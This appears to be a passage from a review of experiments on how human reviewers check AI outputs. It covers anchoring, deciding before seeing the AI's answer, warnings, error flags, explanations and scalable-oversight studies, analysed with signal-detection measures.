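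Seeding also takes up reviewers' time. If 1% of real outputs are faulty, raising the share to 10% takes 10 seeded faults for every 100 real outputs, and raising it to 25% takes 32. Seeding may also lead reviewers to reject more sound outputs. In a queue of 1,000 outputs with 10 faults, catching another 20% of the faults would stop two more, while wrongly rejecting another 2% of the sound outputs would add about 20 false alarms. That may be worthwhile for an agent's payments, but probably not for comments on a games forum.

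## When to show the AI's answer and how to label it

Most review tools show the AI's answer together with the case. That saves time, and a correct answer can prevent a mistake. But if the answer is wrong, the reviewer starts from an error. A tool could instead ask for the reviewer's own decision first, show the AI's answer only on request, or show the answer without saying it came from an AI. These changes are easy to make, and researchers have tested versions of most of them.

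### How an answer seen first biases a check

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has already seen. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common measure of it, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees the AI's figure of 40% and settles on 30%. The weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. In earlier research, people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. Moving halfway is reasonable when the adviser is independent and about as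 good as oneself. Anchoring becomes a problem when reviewers give wrong answers as much weight as right ones.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI improved their estimates overall. Its estimates influenced the experts' second estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and more strongly when time was short. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a threshold used in genetic testing moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was.

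These results probably overstate anchoring, because no group repeated the task without the AI. Where the AI's figure was accurate, some experts would have moved towards it just by looking again, and some would have crossed the threshold by chance. However, the effect of time pressure is consistent with *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. People in that study tended to follow a face-recognition system's labels even when the labels were wrong, although the researchers had told them how accurate the system was.

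The AI's answer may also change what the reviewer looks for. Norman and Brooks describe this effect in X-ray readers given a patient history that suggested disease. A radiologist who sees "bleed" would look for signs of blood and find more of them, while one who sees "no bleed" might stop searching early. Both could feel that they had checked the scan properly.

Finally, agreeing usually takes less work than disagreeing. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and either confirm or change it, and they can confirm it without forming a separate judgement. They reportedly disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials missed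 obvious errors, because the disagreement rate covers all ratings, not just the high-risk ones.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people from Spain, who read three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The witness statements within each case agreed with one another. A fictitious AI gave the right rating in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

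Half of the participants gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's rating, and then confirmed or changed that rating. The others first confirmed or changed the AI's rating, and then gave their own judgement after it had left the screen. The table shows how many participants were right in the third case.

| | Decided first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no AI rating on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
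| Decision to confirm or change the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating made much better judgements. Once it appeared, they lost most of this advantage, and the remaining difference between the groups was not significant. At least 17 of the 49 people who had judged the case correctly gave up their correct answer. Of the 74 people who decided first, only 10 ended up with the AI's rating, while 32 settled on "medium", as anchoring would predict. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had similar results. With the AI's rating on the screen, 31.3% of those who decided first and 29.5% of the others correctly judged all three cases that the AI got wrong.

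Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested two other ways of delaying the AI's answer. Online participants in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man, helped by a real face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the model's answer, and did so on 27% of the pairs. When they didn't ask, they avoided the model's errors but missed its correct answers. When they asked, they followed the answer more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy was about the same whether the answer appeared on request or automatically.

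In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the model's answer only if it differed from theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.3% when the model's answer appeared with the photographs, but the difference was not significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can make people rely less on wrong answers, but also makes them use right ones less.

Their percentages suggest a less favourable reading. The next table counts any decision that differs from the model's answer as a rejection, and gives discrimination (d′) and criterion (c), calculated with the usual formulas for all participants together.

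| | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any AI answer | 74% | 11% | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| AI's answer shown with the photographs | 72% | 6% | 2.13 | 0.49 |
| Final decision, AI's answer shown only after a disagreement | 62% | 4% | 2.03 | 0.70 |

Participants who decided first were right on 74% of the pairs that the model got wrong. Some then changed a correct answer because the model disagreed, and the group's final accuracy on these pairs was 62%, significantly lower than that of people who saw the model's answer from the start. Deciding first therefore made people more willing to accept the model's answers, but not clearly better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Each person saw only three wrong model answers per condition, so the estimates of sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are rough.

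Kokje and colleagues found the opposite when they excluded pairs on which a participant initially made the same mistake as the model. In all the remaining pairs with a wrong AI answer, the participant's first decision was therefore correct. Pairs were not filtered this way for people who saw the model's answer immediately, so the comparison is unfair to them.

### When the AI gets worse during the work

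The face-recognition model was equally accurate throughout. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether deciding first helps people notice that an AI has started to fail. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

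The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the visual display also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise their decision. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

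Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants would have done better by accepting every AI answer, since the AI was right 90% of the time. In later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without its answers. Only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

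Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, people who did this were right 52% of the time, about chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. A simple t-test on that block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09, so this is weak evidence that deciding first lowers accuracy. But the result makes a large benefit unlikely in this setting.

Falling confidence may be the reason. Among people who decided first, confidence in their unaided decisions fell significantly over the four blocks, but the accuracy of those decisions did not. They had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, but not who was right when they disagreed with it, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were doing badly. Deciding first would then have made this worse by making every disagreement obvious. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation.

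### Why deciding first helps in some studies and not in others

The studies disagree less than they seem to. Agudo and colleagues found a large benefit in the judgements people made before seeing the AI's wrong rating, but little or none in their decisions afterwards. Kokje and Schlicker and their colleagues compared final decisions and also found no overall benefit. Asking for a decision first keeps the AI's answer from influencing that decision, but reviewers still have to choose between their own answer and the AI's when the two differ.

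How well people choose depends on what they know about the case and about the AI. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those who answered before seeing the AI's answer did better when the AI was wrong. Most adults know something about food and can defend their choice. The participants in the heart-sound trial rated their skill at listening to hearts 3 out of 5 on average, and a published accuracy figure gave them a reason to trust the AI. Reviewers are likely to give up their answer if they can't explain why it is better.

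A review organisation could therefore keep the first decision and, as Agudo and colleagues suggest, have a human auditor or committee settle disagreements. In 1,000 decisions like those in the face-matching experiment, the first reviewer and the model would disagree about 154 times, with the model right in 98 cases and the reviewer in 56. About 19 shared mistakes would go unnoticed. A perfect second reviewer would reduce the total from 68 errors to 19, though a real one would make mistakes too. The second reviewer should see both answers without knowing which came from the AI, or the same problem would recur.

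This arrangement suits medical scans and appeals better than it suits an agent's commands. It takes longer, and someone approving a command can't easily decide in advance what the agent should do.

### Wrong advice given to trained doctors

Reviewers can also be trained to be critical of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

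Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only half of their cases came with a wrong recommendation, so if the other half were unaffected, a wrong recommendation lowered that rate by about 29 percentage points.

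The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it, or whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because the comparison group received correct recommendations.

Zwaan and others have objected that any wrong information would have the same effect. The objection is strong because the trial had no group that received the same wrong diagnoses from a colleague or a textbook. It is also plausible, since look-alike cases seemed to mislead some of the doctors Mamede and colleagues tested, with no AI involved. If it is right, the trial measures how much doctors rely on what they read, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for the result. The result would still matter to hospitals, since an AI can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors, but warning doctors specifically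 about AI would miss part of the problem.

### The same wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

An experiment can test this objection by keeping the error the same and changing only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, randomly labeled as coming from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The teacher then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

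The grade was always wrong by three points. For some teachers it was too harsh, because four of the five answers were correct and the student deserved an 8. For the others it was too lenient, because only one answer was correct and the student deserved a 2. The table shows the average distance between the teachers' grades and the fair grade.

| Error in the grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's | Adjusted difference |
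|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (p = 0.003) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (p = 0.685) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining distance from the correct grade was 22% larger under the AI label, based on an adjusted difference of 0.30 points. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

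When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, though the 95% confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes modest effects in either direction. However, an analysis of both kinds of error together found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

The label also mattered less than the grade itself. A teacher who left the lenient grade of 5 unchanged would be three points above the fair grade of 2. On average, teachers removed roughly half of the harsh error and less than 40% of the lenient one, whichever label they saw, although the checklist made the fair grade easy to work out. Some of the remaining lenient error may have been deliberate. Some teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade, and they may have thought that a student with one correct answer deserved more than a 2. But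 anchoring on the 5 probably explains much of it, which supports Zwaan's objection. Wrong grades labelled as a colleague's misled teachers too, though harsh errors misled them somewhat more when labelled as the AI's.

The reason for this effect is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute it mostly to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. This is hard to reconcile with their data, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both kinds of error. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. They may instead have expected an algorithm to be strict and consistent, and so seen less reason to question a low grade.

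The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not significant among the others. The differences between these groups are less certain, but they are a reason not to assume that enthusiastic users of AI will be the most careful reviewers of its output.

People can also trust one source more than another without relying on it more. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which people said they trusted an AI's judgement more than another person's, but were about equally accurate with either. Removing the AI label would therefore probably achieve little in most queues. It would also hide useful information, because reviewers who know that a draft came from a language model can look for the kinds of errors such models make. Removing the label is easier to justify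 where AI and human decisions arrive in the same queue and appeals reviewers should treat them alike.

### When correcting takes more work than accepting

Moderation tools often let reviewers accept a flag with one click but require a reason for rejecting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such extra work by having 2,784 people in the US check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one.

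People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer figures that were right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The pattern looks like a higher criterion for rejecting a figure, with little change in discrimination between right and wrong ones.

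Asking reviewers for a correction has a real benefit, because it reduces false rejections. A reviewer who has to find the right figure may discover that the AI's was correct. If most drafts in a queue are sound, this small amount of extra work may prevent needless changes. Making rejection as easy as approval is probably wise where a missed error is expensive, such as in a queue of payments by an agent.

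Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge whether each output is correct and another should correct the rejected ones. The first group would then have no incentive to accept errors to avoid correcting them, but they might miss errors they would have found by looking for the right answer. A tool could instead have every reviewer enter their own figure before showing the AI's, so that agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing. That would take far more time, and it works only for short answers.

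Two other changes had little effect. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already trying. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that a few early errors do not determine how people treat an AI for the rest of a session, at least in a session of ten items.

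Participants caught 82% of figures with misspelt or invented digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. Changing the buttons won't help reviewers who don't understand those definitions.

People with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures used for scoring were wrong, so being quick to reject improved people's scores. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the same sceptics might do worse than people who trust AI. A manager who selected sceptical reviewers because of this result could get many needless rejections.

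### Interfaces that move the criterion

An interface that requires a correction can change reviewers' decisions without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller found in their word-puzzle experiment that showing a recommendation can do the same.

In their results, a lower c means that people were more ready to say that a theme was present. The lower c among people who saw recommendations doesn't show that they became stricter or more lenient towards the AI, because the AI sometimes recommended "yes" and sometimes "no".

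The closest equivalent in review is a moderator who decides whether posts break a rule. Suppose the moderator sees 100 posts that break it and 100 that don't, and judges 80% of each correctly. Now suppose a new interface lowers the criterion by 0.3, which is within the range Benk and Miller found, but leaves d′ unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 20 | 13 |
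| Harmless posts removed | 20 | 29 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 79% |

A manager who tracked only accuracy would see almost no change, even though the number of harmless posts removed had risen by nearly half.

Four of the five groups in the experiment had help from an AI. Three of them saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore alternatives, and all three had a lower criterion than the group working without AI. The fourth could examine the evidence for and against a theme but saw no recommendation, and its criterion did not differ significantly from that of the group without AI. This suggests that the recommendation caused the shift, rather than the presence of an AI.

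The shift was not necessarily harmful. Participants without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present (estimated criterion 1.16), so the recommendations seem to have moved people closer to the neutral value of 0. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common themes are and which error matters more. "Bias" here means a departure from how people would decide alone, which can itself be too cautious.

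Knowing more about the task improved participants' discrimination but did not affect their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. The participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of such puzzles, so the experiment provides little evidence about radiologists or professional moderators.

Showing evidence without a recommendation also slows people down. Participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with that interface, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. For a moderator with 500 posts to review, a similar difference would add more than two and a half hours of work.

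## Warnings, error flags, explanations and added evidence

Besides showing the AI's answer, a review tool can warn that the AI makes mistakes, flag a suspicious part of an output, explain the AI's reasoning or add facts about the case. Designers hope these aids will help reviewers catch errors, and reviewers who get them often reject more outputs. Rejecting more outputs catches more errors even if the outputs are chosen at random, so an increase in caught errors doesn't by itself show that reviewers have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

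### One test for any aid

An aid helps if it raises reviewers' rejection of faulty outputs more than their rejection of sound ones.

| | Faulty outputs rejected (of 100) | Sound outputs rejected (of 900) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50 | 45 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| A warning that only makes the reviewer stricter | 69 | 113 | 1.64 | 0.32 |
| An aid that helps the reviewer see faults | 69 | 45 | 2.14 | 0.57 |

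The warning did not change the reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones (d′), even though rejections of faulty outputs rose by 19 percentage points and rejections of sound ones by less than 8. The reviewer was lenient to begin with, and when a lenient reviewer becomes a little stricter, correct rejections always rise by more percentage points than false ones. The test should therefore use d′ rather than raw percentages.

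Catching 19 more faults may still be worth 68 more needless rejections, but a manager could get the same result by telling reviewers to reject more outputs instead of buying a tool.

The test needs cases with known correct decisions and a comparison group that works without the aid. Ideally, a third group would get a meaningless version of the aid, like the random highlights in Lai and Tan's deception experiment. Hardly any experiments on review aids have all of this.

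### Flags on AI-generated advertisements

An error flag marks part of an output as suspicious. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anoki checks 15-second AI-generated product advertisements. Other AI models, called judges, look for errors. The product judge compares each scene with the seller's photos and might flag a misplaced wheel on a suitcase. The reviewer sees this finding beside the question about the product and must click thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs up copies the finding into the review.

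Five in-house reviewers checked 120 advertisements this way and accepted 75% of the product judge's findings. For a separate set of 120 scenes, people had labelled faults without seeing any findings. The judge flagged 56 of those scenes, but only 26 of the 56 were faulty, a precision of 46%. It therefore seems that the reviewers accepted many false flags.

However, precision depends on how common faults are, as Agarwaal and colleagues point out. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in the main set but only 47% in the labelled one, where it flagged 26 of the 29 faulty scenes and 30 of the 91 sound ones. If those rates held in the main set, about 65% of its scenes were faulty and about 84% of the flags were right. Reviewers who accepted 75% of the flags would then have been slightly too sceptical. But the judge may have flagged more scenes for some other reason, such as a different mix of products,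 in which case the reviewers may have been too trusting.

Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags from a judge that checked speech for mispronounced words. They accepted 90% of the product findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about a wrong shape, colour or logo. The high figure for garbled text may reflect easy checking rather than trust, because anyone can see at a glance that a label is gibberish.

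Two reviewers later checked 60 of the advertisements with all findings hidden. They marked the product wrong in 26% of scenes on average, whereas most reviewers who saw the findings had marked it wrong in 58%. For one of the two, who had reviewed the same advertisements with the findings two weeks earlier, the share fell from 57% to 19%, although any memory of the findings should have made the difference smaller. Spending longer did not make up for the hidden findings. When the two reviewers spent at least 4.1 minutes on a review, the usual time with findings, they marked only 35% of scenes.

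The flags made reviewers reject far more scenes, but nobody labelled these scenes independently, so the flags may have helped reviewers catch faults or led them to reject good scenes. If 65% of the scenes were faulty, reviewers without flags missed more than half of the faults. If only 24% were faulty, as in the labelled set, more than half of the scenes that reviewers rejected with flags were fine. The marks made without flags are too unreliable to show which is true, because the two reviewers barely agreed (a kappa of 0.17).

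### What five reviewers can show

Each reviewer in the advertisement study judged hundreds of scenes, so the fall from 57% to 19% is very unlikely to be due to which scenes happened to come up. It shows that flags can greatly change one person's decisions. Without flags, one reviewer marked 33% of scenes and the other 19%. The second reviewer's rate also dropped from 25% to 12% over the session, while the first reviewer's held steady. We can't tell from two people who differ this much what a typical reviewer would do, even with hundreds of scenes from each.

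The order of the two passes also matters, because the person who reviewed the advertisements both ways always saw the hidden version second and may have been bored with them by then. All five reviewers worked for the company and probably knew what its video generator tends to produce, which new or outsourced reviewers would not.

A company with this kind of tool could learn more by putting false flags on a few scenes it knows have no problems and counting how many of those flags reviewers accept. It should also not assume that a scene is fine because it has no flag. If Anoki had skipped the script question whenever its script judge found nothing, reviewers would not have been asked it in 60 of the 88 reviews where someone marked a script problem.

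### A traffic light for medical advice

A nudge is a small change in presentation that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, whose earlier trial gave doctors flawed ChatGPT recommendations, tested a nudge against automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly divided 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. All the doctors evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

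The nudge showed doctors in the treatment group how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. It also gave each recommendation a red, amber or green light and an accuracy rating, which was the average of ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

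This result is promising, but it averages over cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice, and the test requires the effect on each separately. If the nudge did not change scores on the cases with right advice, it must have raised scores on the cases with wrong advice by about 15 points. It could equally have raised those scores by 20 points and lowered scores on the cases with right advice by 5, because doctors had become suspicious of all the advice.

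The difference would matter in a hospital, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong. If 10% were wrong, the harmless version of the nudge would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, but the version that spreads suspicion would lower it by about 2.5 points. A hospital should therefore consider both effects before adopting the traffic light.

The traffic light may also not be a nudge. A red light means that three other models flagged the recommendation as doubtful, which gives the doctor a second opinion. The improvement may have come from that information rather than from more careful thinking. If so, the method will work only as long as the other models don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. A group that saw only the general accuracy figure would help to separate these two explanations, although people also need experience to learn what such figures mean.

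### Explanations in different formats

An explanation could help a reviewer find the step where the AI went wrong. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in. In the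 table, "overridden" means that the radiologist gave a different diagnosis from the model's, or from the first one on its list. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points (not significant) | +2.5 points (not significant) | +12.2 points (p = 0.001) |
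| Wrong diagnoses overridden | 69–75% | 20–37% | 70% |
| Right diagnoses overridden | 10–19% | 12–25% | 6–9% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 7.2 points ahead of those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists overrode wrong diagnoses about as often with the short answer as with the reasoning. The reasoning seems to have made them slightly more willing to accept correct ones. That is still useful, but a manager who adds explanations to catch more errors may not get that result.

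Part of the advantage also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more case when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a short answer. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. This check leaves out some of the cases where the AI mattered most, and a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness did show an advantage for the reasoning. The figures for overriding depend heavily on the particular cases, because each of these two formats had only four or five wrong diagnoses. Radiologists who overrode a wrong diagnosis may also have replaced it with another wrong one.

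Doctors did worst with the list, even though it was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning. In about three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. This probably applies to other kinds of review too. For example, a moderator who sees five possible rule violations may not think of a sixth.

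Radiologists in the three groups rated the AI's help as about equally useful, so asking reviewers which format they like is a poor way to choose one.

### More facts about the case

A tool can also add facts and leave the judgement to the reviewer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with the patient's history added, with an AI's predictions added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray and gave the probability of each condition. The radiologists gave their own probabilities, which the researchers compared with the consensus of five experienced specialists.

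The history brought radiologists 4.0% closer to the specialists. The average gap was about 22 percentage points, so this gain was less than one point. Part of it may come from radiologists having the same information as the specialists, who had also read the history when they set the standard. However, the main results held under several other definitions of the right answer, including one based on the other participants' assessments.

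Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and their estimates moved 18% closer to its own. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves, but hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

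Extra information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They modelled how a radiologist combines the two sources, roughly as

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before seeing it)

The weight of the evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. A perfect reasoner has b and d equal to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what the reasoner already knows. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b was lower than d), the opposite of automation bias. But they also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

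Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction would normally be three times as likely if the patient had the disease as if they did not. But here it is based on the same shadow, so it adds no information and the right answer is still 20%. A radiologist who treated it as new evidence would triple the odds and arrive at 43%. One who distrusted the AI and gave its prediction half weight (b = 0.5) would arrive at 30%, which is closer but still too high. In the model, underweighting the AI never by itself makes a radiologist do worse than working without it, but counting the same shadow twice can.

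This offers a different explanation for why people follow wrong advice. They may be sceptical enough of the AI but fail to realise that its agreement with them is weak evidence. For example, if a reviewer and a language model have both read the same misleading customer complaint, they could agree because it misled them both.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. A review tool could follow part of this advice by hiding predictions when the AI is unsure. But in a separate fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If reviewers behave the same way, they will check confident predictions least carefully, including the wrong ones.

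### Helping people check answers beyond their knowledge

All these participants had at least some training for the task. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to help people check AI systems that know more than they do. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people working without it or the model alone. This suggested that ordinary conversation might be enough to check a model's answers.

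Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest a less encouraging reason. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and those who sent none did best. People may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

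People can do well by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest, without checking any of its answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the other 60. The person would score about 55 by guessing the other 60, and the model alone would score 70. By deferring on those 60 instead, the person scores 40 + 42 = 82. The 12-point gain over the model comes from correcting its errors on the 40 questions the person knows, while its 18 errors on the rest remain. The strategy no longer improves on the model's score once the model knows everything the person knows.

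The message counts support this explanation only indirectly, because people probably also send more messages about harder questions. In a second task, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read, the number of messages made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided, on contract law, evidence law, surgery or medicine, and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 online participants each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who did were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. When asked directly, the model had been right on three of each participant's four questions, or 75%.

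The participants as a group went against 38% of the model's wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones, a d′ of only about 0.6. Even this overstates how well they detected its errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases where they avoided the model's original mistake, the model had switched to the correct answer during the chat and argued for it. But in 40 others, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies.

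Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, with no clear loss on the other questions. This is the result the test requires, and few other aids come as close to passing it. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong, so someone should repeat the experiment before building a tool based on the result.

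### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its argument for that answer. To help them check the answer, half also received six research questions written by GPT-4, such as what a certain Lojban word means.

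The research questions did not make people more accurate. Those who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. People with the questions moved towards GPT-4's answer less than the others did when it was right, but just as much when it was wrong.

One reason may be that the model that made the mistake also wrote the questions. In the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%.

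In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant who found a legal question hard to follow wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Someone who looks for a contradiction and finds none can reasonably become more confident in an answer. Suppose 25% of answers are wrong and research exposes three in ten of those. When someone finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises from 75% to 81%. But confidence in the exposed answers would drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 57%. In the experiment, that average rose, which suggests that people took finding nothing as stronger evidence than it was. A reviewer who doesn't understand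 the subject will often find no contradiction even when there is one.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and 73% of their answers were right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to prove much, but the AI's answer may have held back the best researchers and helped the worst. A review team could have its best researchers finish an independent check before they see the AI's answer.

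### Evidence and verdicts

Some aids give reviewers evidence about the case, such as a laboratory result, while others give only a verdict, such as a red light. One might expect evidence to help and verdicts to mislead, since reviewers can weigh evidence themselves but can only follow or ignore a verdict.

| Aid | What it supplies | Does it add information that the reviewer and the AI lacked? | Result |
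|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | Evidence | Yes | Small improvement |
| AI's probability for an X-ray | Verdict | Partly, as both read the same image | No improvement on average |
| Traffic light from three other models | Verdict | Yes, if they make different mistakes | Better scores when half the advice was wrong |
| Flag on a scene | Verdict that points to evidence | Probably | Many more rejections, of unknown accuracy |
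| Step-by-step reasoning | Argument for a verdict | Little | No more wrong diagnoses overridden than with a short answer |
| Research questions from the same model | Directions for finding evidence | Only what the reviewer finds | No improvement |
| Arguments for both answers | Arguments for two verdicts | Little | Possibly more accurate when the model was wrong |

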